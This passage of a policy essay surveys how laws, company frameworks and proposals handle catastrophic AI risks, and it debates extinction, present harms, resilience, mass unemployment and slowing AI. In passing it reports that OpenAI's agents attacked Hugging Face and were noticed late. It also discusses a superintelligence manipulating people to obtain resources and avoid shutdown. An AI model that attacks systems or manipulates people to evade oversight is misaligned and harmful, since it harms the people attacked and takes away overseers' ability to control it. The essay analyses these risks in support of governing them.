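The detailed rules are in a 2025 Code of Practice, which companies can sign as one way to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

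| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier or more harmful |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Making large, sophisticated computer attacks possible, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Using persuasion or deception to distort what large groups or important decision-makers believe or do |

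The cyber category includes making attacks easier for people, so it avoids the gap in the American laws. A signatory has to consider attacks in which a criminal directs every step, as well as attacks an AI agent carries out by itself.

For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and add a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, which can mean delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model. The company sets the limits itself but has to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

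The European rules also cover economic harm, but less strongly. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to "economic security" and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power, but not unemployment. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, likewise mentions harm to "public and economic security" but not jobs. Economic security could refer to workers' incomes, but it could also mean a country's ability to keep its banks and supply chains working.

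A company could therefore decide that mass job loss is a systemic risk or that it isn't. Widespread layoffs would affect the EU market, and they could spread through every business that uses a model. But the risk must also be specific to the most advanced models, which is harder to show. If employers could replace clerks with a cheap two-year-old model, the job losses wouldn't depend on the latest capabilities.

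The Code's remedies are also better suited to dangers other than job loss. They include filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how people use it. None of these would stop a firm from using AI to do its bookkeeping, because the model is doing what the customer paid for. Releasing a model to a few users at first could slow job loss, but it would also delay the benefits for everyone else.

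### What companies promise

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul. These documents usually describe the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

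The frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, especially weapons and cyberattacks, and these don't usually include job loss. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet. Many frameworks mention loss of control, but Stelling and colleagues found the planned remedies "vastly underdeveloped", often little more than topics for future research.

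The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. They also depend on how much weight the researchers gave each criterion. But the wording of a framework matters more now that California can fine a company for breaking it. A promise to pause development if a model passes a particular test is enforceable, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise that it "may consider" pausing.

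### Proposals to block dangerous models

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. None had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which could slow job loss as a side effect.

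*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's head, Amodei, also calls for a government power to block model releases. It compares advanced models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. Amodei wants independent testers to examine each powerful model for four dangers: computer attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could stop or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. He would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

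Amodei treats the concentration of power as a separate problem. He worries that a leader could use an army of drones to carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse, and he proposes that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons. This oversight would address a danger that the state laws mostly leave out, but it would restrict governments rather than the release of AI models.

### Where job loss is handled

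The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, includes effects on the labour market under "systemic risks", separately from malicious use and malfunctions. The term has a wider meaning there than in the EU's AI Act, and the report doesn't impose duties on anyone.

Some lawmakers want better information about jobs first. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Such reports rely on employers to say why a job disappeared, and employers may give a reason other than AI, as Amazon did for its January 2026 cuts.

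Amodei's essay calls lasting job displacement "undesirable and dangerous", but doesn't include it among the reasons to block a model. He proposes that governments collect better data and encourage firms to keep their workers, even if this makes the economy somewhat less efficient. He expects that many people would need long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for that support.

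Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed plan at the same time, the *Economic Policy Framework*. It links policies to the US unemployment rate.

| Unemployment rate | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, insurance against lower pay in a new job, tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used up their benefits, rules on how fast firms displace workers |
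| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly a universal basic income paid for by new taxes |

Anthropic wants the measures at 5% to begin before any crisis. The investment accounts would eventually cover every working-age adult and could hold shares in AI companies. They need years to grow, so they would do little for someone who lost a job soon after the accounts began. If they grew large enough, they could give people an income that didn't depend on work or government payments.

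The evidence for the other early measures is mixed. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. A US study found that it helped people return to work and paid for itself, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Tax credits for keeping staff can preserve jobs in a downturn, though they can also keep unproductive firms in business and attract fraud.

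At 10%, the plan relies mainly on unemployment insurance. A US programme already extends benefits when unemployment is high, but the extensions can come late and vary between states, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency laws. Anthropic suggests an automatic, uniform trigger. It cites research on the 2008 recession and the pandemic which found that longer benefits helped families keep spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work. Sustained spending would reduce the risk that layoffs cut demand and cause more layoffs, a risk that Korinek and colleagues' model does not include. But many states still use old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency payments during the pandemic.

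Anthropic would also support rules to slow job displacement once disruption reached this level. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model supports this reasoning.

The plan is least definite about the worst case. Anthropic lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, and possible ways to share the money, but says it isn't ready to recommend any of them. It is also unclear what "historical peaks" means. US unemployment reached about 25% in the Great Depression, more than twice the 11.9% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. If Anthropic means that peak, the extreme scenario would not reach the third level, even though the labour share falls from 60% to about 45%.

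The unemployment rate could also understate severe harm if pay fell fast enough to keep people in work, as it does in one version of the extreme scenario. Anthropic recognises this problem and recommends watching wages, the labour share and the number of people who have left the labour force. But it ties its three levels to unemployment and gives no figures at which the other measures should prompt action. A second trigger, such as a five-point fall in the labour share within three years, would cover cases where people kept their jobs but lost much of their income.

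Some early measures could also become harmful later. Tax credits and wage insurance help people only if they have jobs, so they strengthen the link between work and income. If there were no longer enough work, people would need income that didn't depend on it. Anthropic expects some of these measures to be phased out if unemployment keeps rising, but a temporary slump and a permanent change could look the same for the first year or two.

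The main laws and plans cover the different routes as follows.

| Law or plan | Weapons and computer attacks | Loss of control | Power concentration | Mass unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Yes, but computer attacks only without meaningful human oversight | Yes, if the harm is large enough | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Companies must consider it | Not named, but "economic security" could include it |
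| Company safety frameworks | Usually | Often, with weak remedies | Not usually | Not usually |
| Amodei's proposed testing law | Computer attacks and biological weapons | Yes | No, separate proposals | No, separate proposals |
| Anthropic's economic plan | No | No | Not directly | Yes |

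## The dispute over which routes deserve attention

People who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about what to work on first. Some would start with preventing extinction, because nobody could recover from it. Others would first deal with the harms AI already causes, prepare society for many kinds of shock, treat mass unemployment as a catastrophe in its own right, or slow AI development. A government could do several of these at once, but they compete for money, researchers and lawmakers' time.

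### Extinction first

In a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the Australian minister Andrew Leigh argues that economists have long studied shocks that people recover from, such as recessions and wars, but have largely neglected extinction.

The usual case for putting extinction first relies on expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government can either prevent a disaster that is certain to kill 10 million people or lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. About 8 billion people are alive, so the second choice saves 80 million lives on average, though it will most likely save nobody.

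The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to public spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, he calculates that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

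To estimate how much to spend, he multiplies three numbers:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

Here *s* is the share of GDP that should go to reducing the risk. The first 0.01 means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The second is a 1% chance of extinction over the next two decades. The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The result is about 1.8% of GDP a year. Jones's full model gives 15.8% with his preferred values and an average of more than 8% across many random combinations of values. In some cases the optimal spending is zero, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

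A common objection is that expected-value reasoning lets tiny, uncertain probabilities outweigh everything else. Leigh cites an estimate in which future people could outnumber past and present people by a billion billion to one. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion trillion would save 100,000 future lives on average. Nobody can distinguish a probability that small from zero, and supporters of almost any project could claim to have reduced the risk by that much.

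Jones's calculation avoids this problem because it counts only people alive today and starts from a 1% risk. It is a good argument against ignoring the danger, but a poor guide to how much to spend because it still depends on guesses. A sceptic who put the risk at 0.01% and kept the other two numbers would get 0.018% of GDP, or about $5 billion a year in the United States. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety work lowers the risk of extinction.

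Other critics think people would have many chances to stop a dangerous system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer: "don't build one." Some also point out that an AI system would need people to supply its electricity and chips. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could earn money or manipulate people into supplying what it needed, which assumes abilities far beyond those of present systems. But a chance to switch a system off helps only if people notice the danger, and OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

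### Present harms and the distraction claim

AI already helps people spread misinformation and make fake pornography, and it can reproduce bias in decisions about people. These harms have victims who can describe what happened, and researchers can measure whether a remedy works, which they could not do for efforts to prevent extinction. For example, if a city corrects a program that wrongly refuses benefits, it can count how many fewer people lose them.

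Many critics go further and say that talk of extinction makes present harms worse by distracting people from them. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) objects to the promise of artificial general intelligence, which it describes as central to companies' pitch to investors. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" discussion of AI policy that September.

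Swoboda and colleagues break the claim into steps. Talk of extinction is supposed to increase investment in AI, let executives dominate policy debates, help companies direct attention to the future, and lead politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. They find little evidence for any of these effects. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment. On legislation, California's governor signed several bills on fake media in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent loss of control.

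One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The paper's political examples also predate California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk. That law shows that politicians now pay more attention to catastrophe, but it doesn't show that they pay less attention to anything else.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read five about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated what AI might do.

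The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about AI's ability to cause immediate harm didn't fall, and in the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

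The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about present harms, at least in the short run. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if the public worries about both dangers, a regulator has to divide a limited number of inspectors between them. Records of how agencies and foundations divide their staff and money would better test whether concern about extinction draws these resources away from present harms.

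Some work also serves both aims. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI could make other existential threats worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any news would find it harder to handle a pandemic or avoid a war.

### Resilience and "normal technology"

Better defences could help whatever the cause of a disaster. A country that can produce vaccines quickly is safer from both natural and engineered viruses, even if it doesn't know how likely either is. Such defences are a large part of what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They were objecting to the habit of treating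 AI as something like a separate species.

An updated version gives more weight to AI's abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they expect how fast society changes to depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on how fast AI improves. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a safe way to shorten them.

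They criticise people who think superintelligence will remove such obstacles, including some of the AI industry's fiercest opponents, who see slowing AI as the main way to stay safe. They also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. They prioritise resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also use the article to announce their new research organisation, which will work on these subjects, so they have a professional interest in calling them neglected.

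The data on jobs mostly fit their view so far, since firms have been slow to use AI even for work it could already affect. But this slowness offers less protection from attacks, because a hospital may need years to approve an AI system that a criminal can start using the same day. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need any business to reorganise first.

The position also depends on AI not suddenly accelerating its own development, as Narayanan said of his framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk to AI researchers. He argued that even if it did, no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents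 produced.

Resilience can't help after extinction, because nobody would be left to recover, but most of its supporters don't rely on it alone. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) looks for agreement with the creators of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. The paper supports independent audits, keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself, and preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring.

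### Is mass unemployment a catastrophic risk?

Amodei often discusses economic dangers alongside violent ones. Quartz describes his January 2026 essay as a map of risks including bioterrorism, autocracy and labour market upheaval. According to Fortune (2026), he also fears that a few people could gain personal fortunes in the trillions, and outsize political influence with them.

The main reason to call mass unemployment catastrophic is that people who are no longer needed as workers might lose the power to protect themselves. If they did, the damage could last much longer than a recession.

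There is also a political reason. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that concern rises when the message is about closer harms such as disrupted employment. Job losses were also among the most pressing worries in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A campaign about jobs might therefore win support for controls on AI that a campaign about extinction couldn't. But public concern about job losses doesn't show that they would be catastrophic.

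The extreme form of the problem also gets little study. Economists have modelled wages after full automation, but their models leave out who would hold political power. Treating unemployment as a catastrophic risk would be useful if it brought more researchers to these questions, even if the danger turned out to be small.

However, job loss may be gradual, and a government can reverse many of its effects. It can start paying benefits after people lose their jobs, and raise those benefits if they are too low. This argument is convincing as long as voters can still make the government act, but some people fear that voters might lose that ability.

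The remedies are different too, because testing a model cannot show whether it will harm accountants. That depends on how many firms buy it, what other work is available and how the government taxes the profits. Labour ministries and tax authorities know more about these things than AI evaluators do.

A wider definition could also weaken safety laws. If lost wages counted toward the $1 billion damage threshold in California's law, about 13,000 people each losing $75,000 in a year would reach it. A round of job cuts as large as Amazon's in January 2026 would pass it if AI were the cause. Regulators would then have to handle ordinary layoffs along with escaped AI systems, and more companies would have a reason to oppose the law.

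Swoboda and colleagues find that people on both sides use "catastrophic" and "existential" loosely. They propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction. That would make the term clearer, but it would exclude a future in which everyone survives but can never regain control.

The arguments against classing unemployment as catastrophic are strongest as reasons to keep it out of AI safety law, and much weaker as reasons to ignore extreme unemployment. Governments plan for wars, pandemics and bank failures under separate laws, and could plan for the loss of most paid work in the same way.

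### Would slowing down help?

Slower AI progress would give people more time to prepare for several dangers, and Amodei became more willing to recommend it during 2026. In January, Amodei (2026) warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way" and asked governments to intervene "as surgically as possible". He thought they might eventually need to do much more, but only with stronger evidence of imminent danger. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called this approach dangerously naive because Amodei himself thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, which left little time to collect evidence and then pass laws.

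By September, he wanted companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei gives two reasons for the change. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
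- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei says that a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He says researchers can learn a great deal from present models. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe.

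The plan would probably help most with loss of control, which is the focus of the extra research. It would help less with misuse, because criminals could keep using existing models. It might help least with unemployment, because firms use AI for only a small share of the work it can already affect and could keep automating jobs for years without a better model.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), Altman quickly committed OpenAI to one of the proposals and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but many others objected.

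#### Commercial interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he isn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf thinks every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which was already ahead of its rivals. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, likewise suggests that a costly race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

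Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. Evaluators who earn much less than the staff around them may also hope for a job at the company. METR has admitted that the hope of future invitations affected its report on OpenAI, which gives some support to Karpf's doubt.

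The investor David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, attacked the plan from the right. In a post quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), he told Amodei to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He argued that companies already have good reasons to build reliable models, because customers want them and courts could make a company pay for the damage from a cyberattack.

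A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race, according to ABC News. Lawsuits also do little to deter the worst disasters, since a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after extinction.

A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and some of the people giving this one have quit their jobs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month and said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). His resignation is evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

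#### Lost benefits

Slowing AI could also lead to more deaths by delaying cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction people would accept in return for AI's benefits. If AI only made them richer, they would accept a 33% risk in one standard model, but 2% or less if the pleasure of extra spending faded faster. If AI also halved death rates, even these more cautious people would accept about 25%, because only their total risk of death matters to them, whether the cause is cancer or AI.

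This reasoning gives no weight to future generations, and it compares having AI with never having it. A short delay would do much less harm than never having AI. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually halve that number, a one-year delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. The delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points, but nobody knows whether a year of extra research would achieve that.

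#### Rivalry with China

Trump rejected a proposed slowdown because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. China's foreign ministry accused its supporters of "fearmongering". Amodei himself says that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, which makes it harder to ask China to cooperate.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". A lead could mean having a slightly better model for a few months, and Bauschard asks how that would give a country military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If a small lead isn't decisive, the United States could safely slow down somewhat even without an agreement. If it is, both countries have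 a strong reason to race, and an agreement would need very reliable checks.

### Facts, values and institutions

Better evidence could resolve some of these disputes but not others.

| Question | Mainly about | What could help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI starting to speed up its own development? | Facts | Repeated tests on open-ended research |
| Does talk of extinction take resources from other problems? | Facts | Records of funding and regulators' staff |
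| Could people reverse the effects of mass unemployment? | Facts | Evidence on whether voters keep their influence as employment falls |
| How much do future people matter? | Values | Moral argument |
| How much risk is a cure for cancer worth? | Values | Public debate, once the odds are clearer |
| Who should check AI companies? | Institutions | Comparison of voluntary and compulsory inspections |
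| Should safety law cover job loss? | Institutions | Trials of separate economic plans |

A single argument often mixes these kinds of question. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts popular accounts of AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, which are roughly their positions on whether AI is good or bad, how well it works, and where it is going. She calls these accounts hype, doom, denial and normalcy. Two people can agree that AI will improve quickly and still disagree about whether that is good.

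The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the remaining dispute over whether AI is a normal technology depends only on whether AI will learn to do everything people can do, and do it better. If it does, theahura thinks that, almost by definition, no jobs will be left. But comparative advantage, or laws that reserve some jobs for people, could still leave some paid work.

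Disagreements about values can greatly change which routes seem to deserve attention. Leigh points out that economists often discount the future by 3% to 5% a year. Applied to human lives, a 5% rate implies that Christopher Columbus mattered more than all 8 billion people alive today. Few people would accept that, but rejecting it doesn't settle how much future people matter. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists. On that view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but does no harm to people who are never born.

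Neither Karpf nor Sacks wants AI companies to design their own system of regulation. Sacks would rely on customers and lawsuits instead, while Karpf wants the government to enforce rules. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already be much more aggressive.
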